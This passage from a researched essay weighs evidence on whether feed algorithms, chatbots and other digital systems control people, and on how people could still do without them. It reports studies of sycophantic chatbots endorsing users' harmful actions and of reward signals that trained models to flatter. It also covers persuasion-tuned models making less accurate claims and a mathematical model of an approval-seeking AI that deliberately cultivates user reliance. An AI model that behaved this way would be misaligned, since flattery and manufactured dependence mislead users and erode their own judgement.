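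These experiments were limited because they lasted only three months, while some volunteers may have used Facebook for ten years, and because they took place around an election, when many people have already made up their minds. The volunteers' friends also kept their usual feeds, so the experiments can't show how politics would change if everyone's feed did. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that during the experiment Facebook introduced emergency measures that reduced the amount of untrustworthy news in its ranked feed. The comparison was therefore partly with a feed that had less untrustworthy news than usual.

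### Experiments on X

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked about 800 users of Twitter (now X) to judge posts chosen by its ranking algorithm and posts from a chronological feed (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). Among political posts, 62 per cent of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of the chronological ones, and 46 per cent expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38 per cent. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose. The experiment compared what users saw, but did not track what happened to them afterwards.

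*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment on X during the 2024 US election campaign, run without the platform's help. The 1,256 American volunteers installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic rules, and moved these posts down or up the feed. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt about 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare this to about three years of ordinary change in American opinion. They don't know how long the effect lasted, and the extension worked only in a browser, not in the phone app.

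In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who were switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one engaged more with X and moved towards conservative positions. They put more weight on issues that Republicans stress, were more critical of the criminal investigations of Donald Trump, and had a lower opinion of Ukraine's president. The differences were roughly five to seven percentage points. Users' party loyalties and feelings about the other party did not change.

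People who switched from the ranked feed to chronological order showed no comparable change. One reason seems to be that the ranked feed had shown them conservative activists, whom they then followed and kept seeing after the switch. A ranked feed can therefore have a lasting effect that researchers miss if they only test switching it off.

### Why the results differ

The Facebook and X experiments agree more than their headlines suggest. On Facebook, researchers took the ranking away from people who were used to it and saw no change in attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues found the same on X. Views changed only among X users who were new to the ranking or returning to it, and the Facebook experiment had no such group. People who had chosen a chronological feed may be unusual, so we can't assume that the ranking had once affected everyone else as much.

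The experiments also differed in how much of the feed they changed. Piccardi and colleagues' browser extension moved one kind of hostile post and left most of the feed alone. Putting a whole feed in chronological order can remove some insults but add some dubious news, and the effects may cancel out. That could explain why the extension changed feelings about the other party and the chronological feed didn't.

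The platforms also differ. People use X largely for news and argument, while a Facebook feed in 2020 contained many posts from relatives. X's ranking in 2023 also favored one political side, which another ranking might not do, by promoting conservative posts and demoting traditional news outlets. These results therefore don't support a general figure for how much algorithms change opinions. They are also dated, because X has replaced the code that Gauthier and colleagues tested.

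### Chatbots told to persuade

Unlike a feed, a chatbot can reply to a person's objections. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports that AI systems persuaded people better than champion debaters did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

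Earlier experiments suggest that training and instructions contribute to this ability. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and those claims were less accurate.

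In such experiments, someone has chosen an opinion or a donation in advance and set the system to influence it. They show what a company or government could deliberately do with a chatbot, but not that a chatbot has any such effect when someone asks it an everyday question, such as how to descale a kettle.

### Chatbots in ordinary use

In ordinary use, the better-documented risk is flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming somebody. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering chatbot were surer that they were right and less willing to reconcile. They also rated its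 answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

The word "dependence" in the title is stronger than the evidence supports. Someone who would use a chatbot again doesn't yet need it, in Emerson's sense, if she can still ring her sister instead. The experiments also didn't track whether people later made up after all. But they do show how dependence could begin, since people preferred the chatbot that made them less likely to repair their other relationships.

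Companies can train chatbots to flatter users without intending to. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a language model on the "Love" reactions that users gave its messages. These reactions were a practical signal and correlated with users staying longer. Used alone, they would mostly have rewarded a positive tone, so the developers combined them with checks on helpfulness and accuracy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it was excessively flattering. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery.

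How often real conversations go wrong is a separate question. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage*, used AI to classify about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's value judgements, or lead the user to act against his or her own values. (Two of the authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.)

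Severe cases were rare. About 1 conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. Milder cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations. A million conversations would include roughly 170 with a severe potential to distort actions, and chatbots hold far more than a million. In some of these severe cases, Claude wrote complete messages for users to send to a partner, and a few users who sent them later said they regretted it.

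In most of the conversations, users asked Claude what to do, often repeatedly, and Claude told them without pushing them towards anything. Users tended to rate these conversations more highly than others at the time. Those who seemed to have acted on the advice and regretted it gave lower ratings, but those who had come to hold false beliefs kept giving high ones. Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to harm here.

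Anthropic's study is limited because it covers only the company's own chatbot and an AI made most of the judgements. It usually measures potential for harm rather than actual harm, because a conversation seldom shows what someone did next. The study also found that these patterns became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but it did not establish whether Claude or the people using it had changed.

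### The advice-channel model

Most of the chatbot studies look at single conversations. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study a long relationship. The AI in the model can only give advice, and the user is free to ignore it. But the more she uses it, the less she checks its advice. Oberman's example is a driver who starts by asking an assistant for directions, finds that it is usually right, and a year later follows it turn by turn and couldn't work out the route herself.

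The model describes her reliance by a number $\varepsilon$, the fraction of her behaviour that follows the advice. After each message it becomes

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

where $\eta$ measures how much the message builds reliance and $\delta$ how quickly reliance fades. The AI is rewarded for the user's approval. In each round, it can give a plain answer, which earns the most approval now and builds no reliance, or a "cultivating" one, which is engaging or flattering but slightly less useful. Cultivating costs it a little approval now. It gains approval later, because a user who relies on the AI questions it less and rates the same answers more highly. Cultivating is therefore an investment, and whether it pays depends on how long the relationship will last.

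In Oberman's numerical example, a cultivating message costs 0.1 of approval and makes up 1 per cent of the gap between the user's present reliance and complete reliance. Each unit of reliance adds one unit of approval per round, nothing fades, and the AI values approval 5 per cent less for every round it has to wait. Suppose that it cultivates in the first of fifteen rounds. It then gains, over the other fourteen,

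$$0.01 \times (0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots + 0.95^{14}) \approx 0.097$$

This is slightly less than the cost, so it does best by giving plain answers throughout. In a sixteen-round session, the gain is about 0.102, which exceeds the cost, so cultivating is the better strategy.

The switch between fifteen and sixteen rounds makes little difference at first. In the sixteen-round session, the AI gains from cultivating reliance only in its first message, which raises the user's reliance from zero to 1 per cent. With the same figures but no end to the relationship, the AI would cultivate reliance for 64 rounds, until the user followed its advice nearly half the time, and then give plain answers. In the example, the advice always favours an easy option over a harder one that the user values. She would therefore choose the easy option nearly half the time, although what she wants has not changed.

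Oberman uses the model to test some proposed safeguards. One is to check, before release, that no single message can change a user's behaviour by more than her current level of reliance allows. Every message passes automatically, because advice can only affect the part of her behaviour that follows advice, so the check doesn't stop her reliance from rising. Erasing the AI's memory often enough removes its incentive to increase her reliance. A fixed cap on reliance, if it could be enforced, limits how much control she loses. Neither erasing memory nor capping reliance undoes the effects of choices she has already made, and both would make a helpful adviser less useful.

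### What the model assumes

Oberman offers no data, and the results depend on several simplifications. In each round, the user either follows the AI's recommendation or does what she would have done anyway. A real driver might instead take a suggested detour as a sign of heavy traffic and choose a third road. The model also leaves out changes in what the user wants, which is the subject of preference-shift research, and the loss of her own skills through lack of practice. Leaving out skill loss probably makes the model too optimistic, because erasing an AI's memory would not help a driver remember a route she has forgotten.

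The assumption that flattery lowers approval in the short term is doubtful. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated flattering answers as better straight away. If that is typical, a chatbot doesn't have to give up early approval to gain more later by flattering people, and one trained only on immediate ratings would learn to flatter too. Erasing its memory every fifteen rounds would then not help. OpenAI's mistake and the "Love" reactions roughly suggest that training on better measures of quality might.

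It is also unclear whether any real chatbot maximises approval over a whole relationship, as the modelled one does. But developers can indirectly optimise a chatbot for long-term results by choosing a version because its users stay for months.

Oberman, citing Pettit on domination, measures a user's power by what she could still secure for herself whatever the AI advised. If an AI could determine half of what she does, she has lost a lot of power in this sense, even if its advice is excellent. The model credits the AI for actually helping in a separate term. A high $\varepsilon$ means that an adviser could control much of what someone does, but to judge the effect on her, one also has to know what it advises.

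### Which effects amount to control

Control requires both a reliable outcome and a correction for deviations, and most of the measured effects lack at least one of these.

| Measured effect | Did a system aim at it? | Does the system adjust when people deviate? | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More time on Facebook and Instagram with a ranked feed | Largely, since the ranking favours engagement | Yes, for each user | Weak control |
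| More conservative views with X's ranked feed | Nobody has shown that it did | Nobody has shown that it does | Influence |
| Feelings about the other party after hostile posts move up or down | The researchers chose which posts to move | No | Influence |
| Greater certainty and less willingness to make up after flattery | No | No | Influence |
| Conversations in which users let Claude decide | No | Not as far as the study shows | Influence |
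| Opinions and donations when an AI is told to persuade | Yes, on somebody's instructions | It can, during the conversation | Strong influence, and sometimes perhaps control |

The case that platforms control people is strongest for time and attention. But people with a chronological feed still spent about four fifths as long on Facebook as those with the ranked feed, so the ranking explains only part of why people stay. An average also doesn't show how reliably the ranking affects any one person. Kuaishou's system has a more specific aim and might control some viewers' spending, but the published results don't distinguish steering viewers from showing them what they already wanted.

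An effect on people's opinions can matter more than an effect on how they spend their time, even if it amounts to influence and not control. A shift of a few percentage points could decide a close election. But nothing in the experiment on X shows that the ranking put more pressure on users who stayed liberal, as a system that controlled their views would have to. If somebody at X had chosen the ranking weights to move opinion, that person would have been trying to control users. Gaps in the published code make it hard for outsiders to check whether this happened.

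Persuasive chatbots come closer to controlling people because they can switch arguments when one fails. Whoever writes a chatbot's instructions chooses its goal. Even so, a chatbot could raise average donations by a large amount while most people gave nothing, and people can end the conversation. Ending it would be harder for someone who relied on the same chatbot for work and companionship.

Krupiy argues that many everyday uses of AI involve exercising power over people by default. These measurements suggest that whether they do depends on the system's target and how well the system can pursue it. The feed experiments described here measured how people responded to changes in the software, but to detect control, researchers also need to measure how the software responds when people change their behavior. A direct test would have a random group of users try to halve their time on an app,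 and record whether the app responded with different posts or more notifications and whether these brought people back.

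## Whether people can still do without these systems

Researchers have paid people to give up Facebook and have blocked the internet on people's phones. They measured the effects on those people, not whether the software acted to bring them back. Their results are still relevant to *exit*, which means giving up a system without losing more than a person or institution can bear. A system can't steer people very far against their wishes if they can easily leave, but it can steer them further if leaving would mean losing their friends or their job.

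### A month without Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much money they would want to leave the site for four weeks. About three in five would do it for $102 or less. The researchers paid some of these users, chosen at random, to deactivate their accounts before the November 2018 midterm elections, and about nine in ten of those paid stayed away as agreed.

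People who were paid to leave Facebook gained about an hour a day, which they spent partly with family and friends and partly watching television alone. They knew less about the news and held less polarised views. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone in the middle of a group of a hundred up three or four places. When the payments ended, most went back, but they used Facebook over a fifth less than people who had never left.

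The gain in well-being is small, and a later experiment found even smaller gains. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* compares people who deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the 2020 American election with people who did so for only the first of those weeks. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users.

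Most people who were paid to leave Facebook for a month managed to do so, and they felt slightly better for it. But two in five of the original group had asked for more than $102, and the researchers did not test how they would manage without it. Some of them may have run a shop through Facebook or had no other way to reach a mother abroad.

### Two weeks without the internet on a phone

In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025), volunteers agreed to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and go online on a laptop. One group blocked the internet for the first two weeks and the other for the next two, so each group served as a comparison for the other.

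Of the 467 people who committed to the block, 266 set up the app and only 119 kept the block on for at least 10 of the 14 days. Even so, average phone use in the first group fell from 5 hours 14 minutes a day to 2 hours 41 minutes, then rose to 4 hours 25 minutes in the two weeks after the block.

Well-being improved by 0.45 standard deviations and mental health by 0.56, far more than in the Facebook experiments. People also did better on a test of sustained attention, by about as much as if they had been ten years younger. These averages cover the 313 people who completed all three surveys, including those who had stopped using the block. People who dropped out of the surveys had started with worse mental health, so the averages are less informative about them.

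Castelo and colleagues compare the change in depression symptoms with the effect of antidepressants, but warn that their volunteers differed from the patients in drug trials. The volunteers also knew what the researchers were testing, and had presumably signed up because they hoped the intervention would help. Castelo and colleagues report in the abstract that 91 per cent of participants improved on at least one of three outcomes, which is only slightly more than the roughly 88 per cent expected if each outcome had been a coin toss.

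People may not need to give up these systems completely. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German trial in which some people gave up their smartphones for a week and others used them an hour less each day. Both groups did better than people who changed nothing, but four months later the benefits were larger and steadier among those who had only cut down.

Some people probably failed to complete the experiment because they needed their phones, for instance to show a train ticket or approve a bank payment. Others may have missed their usual videos or never got round to setting up the app, neither of which is dependence. The experiment can't separate these reasons, so the low completion rate doesn't prove that people depended on their phones.

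The courier could not have taken part, because without mobile internet she would have lost two weeks' pay. All these experiments rely on people who are willing to leave for a modest payment or none, so they reveal least about the people who would lose the most by leaving.

### Apps that students use but would abolish

In the Facebook experiments, people left while most of their friends stayed. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) also asked what people would want if everyone could leave together. A *collective trap* is a product people use because others do, although many would prefer that nobody used it.

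The experiment involved more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers first asked how much money each student would want for deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked the same question, assuming that all the other participating students at the university had also been offered money to leave. Lastly, they asked how much each student would value having every participant's account deactivated, including their own. Students could ask for money to accept this or pay to have it happen.

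| Average for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment they want for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they want if other students have been asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Payment they would make for everyone to leave, themselves included | $24 | $6 |

The first row suggests that students value the apps, and the last suggests that on average they would be better off if the apps disappeared from campus. Both can be true, because each answer compares using the app with something different. Let $u(1, X)$ be a student's well-being if she uses TikTok and a share $X$ of other students use it too, and $u(0, X)$ her well-being if they use it and she doesn't. Set her well-being when nobody uses it, $u(0, 0)$, at zero. The value of her own account is then

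$$u(1, X) - u(0, X)$$

and the value to her of TikTok's existence is

$$u(1, X) - u(0, 0) = u(1, X)$$

Based on the average answers for TikTok, $u(1, X)$ is −$24, so the average user is $24 worse off than if nobody had TikTok. An account is worth $55 to her, so $u(0, X)$ is −$79. If she alone left, she would be $79 worse off than if nobody had it. She therefore stays, which makes leaving a little harder for everyone else.

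Among students who didn't use the apps, 83 per cent of those not on TikTok and 56 per cent of those not on Instagram would have paid something to have everyone leave. This is direct evidence against economists' usual assumption that a product doesn't affect people who don't use it, which would set $u(0, X)$ at zero. On that assumption, a student who demands $55 to give up TikTok must be benefiting from it.

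To encourage honest answers, the researchers told students that they might later receive a real offer, at a randomly chosen price, and that the offer would depend on their answers. The campus-wide deactivation was less certain, because it would happen only if two thirds of a university's students joined the study. Students put the chance of this at about 45 per cent for Instagram. Those who thought it more likely were more willing to pay, so doubts about the plan probably made the trap look smaller than it is.

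A dislike of technology companies might also have explained the answers, so Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with navigation apps. Students valued these apps even when the choice applied to everyone, presumably because people don't feel left out when their classmates use them.

The evidence has two weaknesses. Only 57 per cent of the students who began the TikTok survey and 46 per cent of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, so people who dislike the apps may have been more likely to stay in. The answers also don't match well. In the payment questions, 60 per cent of TikTok users preferred a campus without it, but when asked directly, only 33 per cent said they would rather live in a world without it. Part of the difference may be because a four-week break on one campus isn't the same as abolishing TikTok permanently. In either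 case, many students wanted TikTok to exist, and a ban would make them worse off.

The trap works without anyone steering the students, much as competition forced Butler's mill owners to buy new looms. The researchers asked users who wished the apps didn't exist why they still used them, and 76 per cent of those on Instagram and 40 per cent of those on TikTok mentioned the fear of missing out. Describing research at the University of New South Wales, Donaldson (2026) writes in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* that platforms don't have to addict people if leaving is worse than staying.

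Companies can make the trap worse, however. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Product market traps in social media* that a platform can attract users by making things worse for people who stay away. TikTok hides a video's comments from people without an account, and X shows them only part of a discussion. Neither restriction improves the service for existing users.

Rachael Brown, a philosopher at the Australian National University, applies a broader idea from evolutionary biology to smartphones. In a *cultural fitness trap*, according to the university's magazine, ANU Reporter, a behaviour or technology becomes so rewarding and so embedded in a society that individuals struggle to opt out even when it harms them. Unlike the students' trap, this kind can hold people who don't want the technology to disappear. A parent might love her phone and still struggle to do without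 it because the school, the dentist and the football club all assume she has it with her.

Brown and the evolutionary biologist Robert Brooks have compared smartphones to parasites. Brown suggests that people ask who benefits when they use their phones, because they feel they are gaining something even while a company exploits their attention. She also stresses how much phones have helped people with disabilities or diabetes. For someone who checks her blood sugar on her phone, giving up the phone is very different from giving up TikTok.

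### Doctors who got used to help

People can also lose the ability to do a job without a machine. Forgetting how to do long division after relying on a calculator is a mild example. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls this loss *enfeeblement* when people come to depend on AI for mental tasks they used to do themselves. The loss matters more when a doctor relies on an AI that may be unavailable.

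The best-known evidence comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI at the end of 2021 for colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The AI marks possible polyps on the screen. Doctors particularly want to find adenomas, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer. The clinics used the AI only on some days, so Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues could compare how experienced doctors performed without it before and after they had got used to having it. They published the results in 2025 as *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

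In the three months before they began using the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without it. If the two groups of patients were similar, the doctors missed adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found one. The researchers suggest that doctors who expect the AI to point things out become less attentive when they work without it.

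The decline is large, but its cause is uncertain because the study compared two periods and did not randomly choose which doctors got used to the AI. The clinics also became much busier, with 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, and tired or hurried doctors find less. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but this doesn't rule out the extra work as a cause.

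In the same study, doctors using the AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. In randomised trials elsewhere, AI had usually raised detection. Either the doctors had become worse even with its help, or something else about the clinics or their patients had changed. If something else had changed, it could also explain part of the decline without AI.

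Three months is also a very short time in which to lose a skill that each doctor in the Polish study had practised more than 2,000 times. A habit of relying on the machine could form that quickly, and a few weeks without it might break the habit. Losing the skill for good, or never learning it, would be much more serious. A doctor who trains entirely with AI has no unaided skill to fall back on when it fails, and the study included no such doctors.

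If the AI finds more cancers overall, a hospital might reasonably accept some loss of skill among its doctors, as people did when calculators arrived. But that loss makes it harder to stop using the AI. A clinic that dropped its supplier over new prices would have to rely on doctors who are now worse at finding cancers on their own.

### The day the computers crashed

On 19 July 2024, many institutions had to manage without their computers at short notice. Early that morning, CrowdStrike, an American company whose security software protects other companies' computers, sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers that received it. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already disabled about 8.5 million computers.

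Those computers were fewer than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Their failure did a lot of damage because large organisations that do essential work were the most likely to have bought the software. Airlines grounded flights, some American hospitals postponed non-urgent operations, and many family doctors in England couldn't open their patients' records or send prescriptions to a pharmacy.

In these cases, people mostly fell back on paper. English doctors wrote prescriptions by hand, and some airline staff in India wrote out boarding passes. This worked tolerably well for tasks one person could do with a pen and a list. It was slower, and doctors without the records had to ask patients what they were taking, but patients could still get their medicine.

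Delta Air Lines took much longer to recover than its main rivals. It cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because the software that matched crews to planes couldn't catch up. Thousands of pilots and flight attendants were in the wrong cities, and each had legal limits on working hours. Delta had people who understood the problem, but there were too many combinations for them to work through by hand. For a few days, the airline came close to what Kaczynski imagined, a society so complex that people could no longer make its decisions themselves.

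Repairing the computers took far longer than correcting the fault. A crashed computer couldn't download the correction, so technicians often had to restart machines one at a time and delete a file from each. CrowdStrike's chief executive said on 25 July, six days after the outage, that more than 97 per cent of the affected systems were running again.

The outage didn't involve AI or any attempt to control anyone, but it shows how disruptive it is to lose a system suddenly and without a plan. The disruption depended on the task and on what alternatives people had kept. A clinic with a prescription pad could still write prescriptions, while an airline that had lost the same kind of computer had no working crew schedule. The outage also lasted only days. An institution that chose to give up a system would at least have time to prepare, but it would then have to do without the system permanently.

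### The chatbot that users wanted back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed older models from the ChatGPT menu, including GPT-4o, which many people liked for its warmth. Customers objected, and some who had talked to GPT-4o every day for months wrote online that they had lost a friend or a creative partner. Within about a day, chief executive Sam Altman promised to bring it back for paying customers. He admitted that the company had underestimated how much the things people liked about it mattered to them.

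There is no evidence that GPT-4o tried to keep itself running. OpenAI kept it available because people wanted it. They may have wanted it partly because the company had trained it on what users approved of. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to the model because it flattered people too much. A model that people grow fond of is harder to retire than one they only find useful, whether or not it aims to stay in use.

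In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, but with hundreds of millions of users, that was still several hundred thousand people. Some of them protested again, and thousands signed petitions, but this time OpenAI retired the model anyway.

Emerson's account of power explains the difference fairly well. In August 2025 the protesters included many paying customers who might have cancelled, so OpenAI depended on them to some extent. Six months later, most people had moved to newer models and OpenAI could do without the rest, so the users most attached to GPT-4o were less able to keep it than before.

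People can switch off a chatbot that others love, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But the company's first attempt failed within a day, even though it had a replacement ready. If a hospital or a tax office had built its work around GPT-4o, OpenAI would have faced customers with contracts and lawyers as well as unhappy users.

### Having the switch and being able to use it

These cases show that being able to turn a machine off is different from being able to do without it, though people often confuse the two. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an organisation may keep both the legal authority to stop a system and physical access to it, yet find stopping it harder and harder because the organisation has no workable alternative.

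The paper lists six things on which the ability to intervene depends. People must be able to observe what a system is doing, find the parts responsible, and cut those parts off, and somebody must have the authority to order this. The other two, how much important work depends on the system and whether an independent fallback can take over, determine whether people can tolerate the consequences of intervening. The paper gives no measurements and no method for weighing the six.

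Delta had the first four in July 2024, since it owned its computers and could turn any of them off, but it had no fallback for scheduling crews. OpenAI was in a stronger position when it paused training in September 2026, because a model in training has no customers yet. The courier can delete the app this evening, but she will still have to pay rent on the first of the month.

A fallback also has to be independent of the system that failed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that safeguards which look separate may fail together if they rely on the same infrastructure. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed a company's spare computers along with its main ones if both had installed it. A law firm that pays for two AI assistants gains little protection if both run on one supplier's model.

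Stopping a system doesn't undo what people have done on its advice. If a bank discovers that its lending software has been turning down good applicants for a year, switching it off protects future applicants, but those it wrongly rejected have already lost the houses they wanted. The paper therefore treats stopping a harmful process and recovering from it as separate tasks.

How hard it is to switch these systems off can change. Winner described how a technology builds up a chain of supporting systems. People could also gradually build up the means to do without it, though they seldom have much reason to until something goes wrong. Several laws are now meant to give them a reason.

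### Taking one's data, friends and rating along

Data portability, a right under European Union data protection law since 2018, lets people take their records with them when they leave a service. It helps with photographs and contacts, but it can't free anyone from a collective trap, because the student's friends are still on TikTok after she has downloaded her videos.

*Interoperability* goes further by letting people on one service communicate with people on another, as users of different email providers can. If Instagram worked this way, a student could leave it and still see her friends' posts. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Meta to open WhatsApp to other messaging services that ask. In November 2025, Meta said that WhatsApp users in Europe would be able to exchange messages with users of BirdyChat and Haiket. Few people have friends on either service, so for now the rule matters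 more to small companies trying to grow than to people who want to leave WhatsApp.

The United States has no equivalent. The ACCESS Act, a bill that would require large platforms to make their services work with those of competitors, was still in a Senate committee in June 2026. Bursztyn and colleagues note that earlier versions failed, and that a court dismissed the government's case against Meta for buying Instagram and WhatsApp. They are not sure that breaking up such companies would have freed anybody from the trap. Students who felt obliged to use one large platform might feel obliged to use several smaller ones instead.

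The most useful measure for the courier is the EU's directive on platform work, which member states must write into national law by 2 December 2026. It gives people who work through an app the right to take their data, including their ratings, elsewhere. It also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close an account. However, the directive doesn't require a rival app to consider her old rating, so she might still get the worst jobs after switching, even if that rating was five stars.

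Businesses that rent computing have gained similar protection. Under the EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, cloud providers have to help customers move to a competitor and must phase out the fees they charge for it. That should make businesses less locked in, at least for stored data. But a company that has spent two years adapting its work to one AI model will still have to adapt it again if it switches.

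### The right to stay offline

Portability helps people move from one system to another, but someone who wants to use no such system needs an office with a counter, a telephone line that a person answers, or a shop that takes cash. In June 2023, 94 per cent of voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva approved adding a right to "digital integrity" to the canton's constitution, including a right to a life offline. Since October 2024, Norwegian law has required most shops to accept cash from consumers.

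These rights to offline service also protect people who don't normally use it. A shop that keeps a cash drawer for a few elderly customers can serve everyone else when the card network fails. But offline service costs money every day, and the cost per person rises as fewer people use it. Officials at a town hall with three visitors a week will be tempted to open the counter only one morning a month, which would satisfy many such laws but help very few people.

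The law also can't do much about what other people expect. If a football club announces its matches in a group chat, a parent who isn't in the chat has no public office to complain to. She can ask the coach to ring her instead, but he may stop after the first couple of matches.

### Making an app easier to put down

Other rules try to make the product easier to stop using. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user. The 2020 experiments showed that a different feed can reduce the time people spend on a platform, but the volunteers didn't choose theirs. A default will affect more users than an option they have to find in a menu, so Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that regulators consider changing the default number and type of notifications.

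In February 2026, the European Commission took the preliminary view that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act through its addictive design, including endless scrolling and autoplaying videos. In the United States, families have sued Meta and other companies over similar features. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the families' lawyers argue that the products' design caused the harm. If courts accept this argument, companies would have a reason to build stopping points into their feeds even if Congress does nothing.

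Limits on design help more with habit than with the trap of using an app because everyone else does. Removing endless scrolling would help a woman who meant to go to bed at eleven but stayed up on her phone. It would do less for a student who opens Instagram because everyone at the party will have seen the same post. To address the trap, Bursztyn and colleagues recommend that regulators look at features whose main purpose is to exclude people without accounts.

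Bursztyn and colleagues also consider a tax on social media use. It could drive away people who use a platform only because others do, which would relieve the pressure on those who have stayed off it. But it would make the platform less valuable to people who enjoy it, and the researchers acknowledge that the effect on people the tax drives away is unclear. A company could also offset the tax by paying its users to stay.

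### Leaving together

A fairly obvious remedy for a collective trap is for everyone to leave at the same time. Schools can arrange this most easily. By early 2026, 34 American states and the District of Columbia had banned or restricted phones in schools. When all the pupils' phones are in lockers, no pupil misses something her classmates are seeing, so a rule for everybody may bother her less than a rule for her alone. Australia has gone further by banning children under 16 from having social media accounts. The better such a ban works, the fewer children it leaves out. If half of them get round it, the other half are off social media while their peers are still on it, which the students in the experiment would have paid to avoid.

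Adults can agree to limits voluntarily. Adrian Ward, who worked with Castelo on the phone experiment, suggested in McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone* that workplaces might vote to cut back on mobile internet together. Some of Bursztyn's team have founded a company, Nomo, which works with retailers to encourage groups of people to spend time away from social media at once. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether such schemes will catch on, and because their business depends on the idea, it needs independent testing. The phone experiment gives some reason for doubt, since three quarters of the people who promised to stay offline for two weeks failed to do so. But each of them was trying alone, and these schemes would have people try together.

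### Practising for the day it fails

Institutions can most easily prepare to do without a system before they have to. The US Navy stopped teaching its officer cadets to navigate by the stars in 2006, when satellite navigation seemed to have made the skill pointless, and began again in 2015 because of worries that an enemy might jam or hack the satellites. The cadets' navigation can be less accurate than a satellite's, as long as it gets the ship home.

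Hospitals could apply the same idea to AI. The Polish clinics used theirs only on some days, which kept the doctors practising without it, though the results suggest this may not have been enough. A clinic might also record each doctor's detection rate without AI and arrange extra training when it falls. It would then know how switching off the AI would affect detection, which most institutions would now have to guess.

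The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to test at least once a year how they would keep operating if their computer systems failed. They must also have a plan for leaving any supplier that supports a critical part of their work. Such a plan may be of little use if nobody has tried it, and a bank can't easily rehearse a complete change of supplier. But the law does make banks find out which tasks their staff could still do without these systems.

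Unless a rule requires organizations to prepare for working without these systems, competition tends to eliminate such preparations. A hospital that keeps enough staff to draw up its rota by hand pays for them every month, while a competing hospital saves the money and takes the risk that its software will fail. In years when the software works, the second hospital looks better run. The first can more easily afford to keep its staff if the law requires both to do so.
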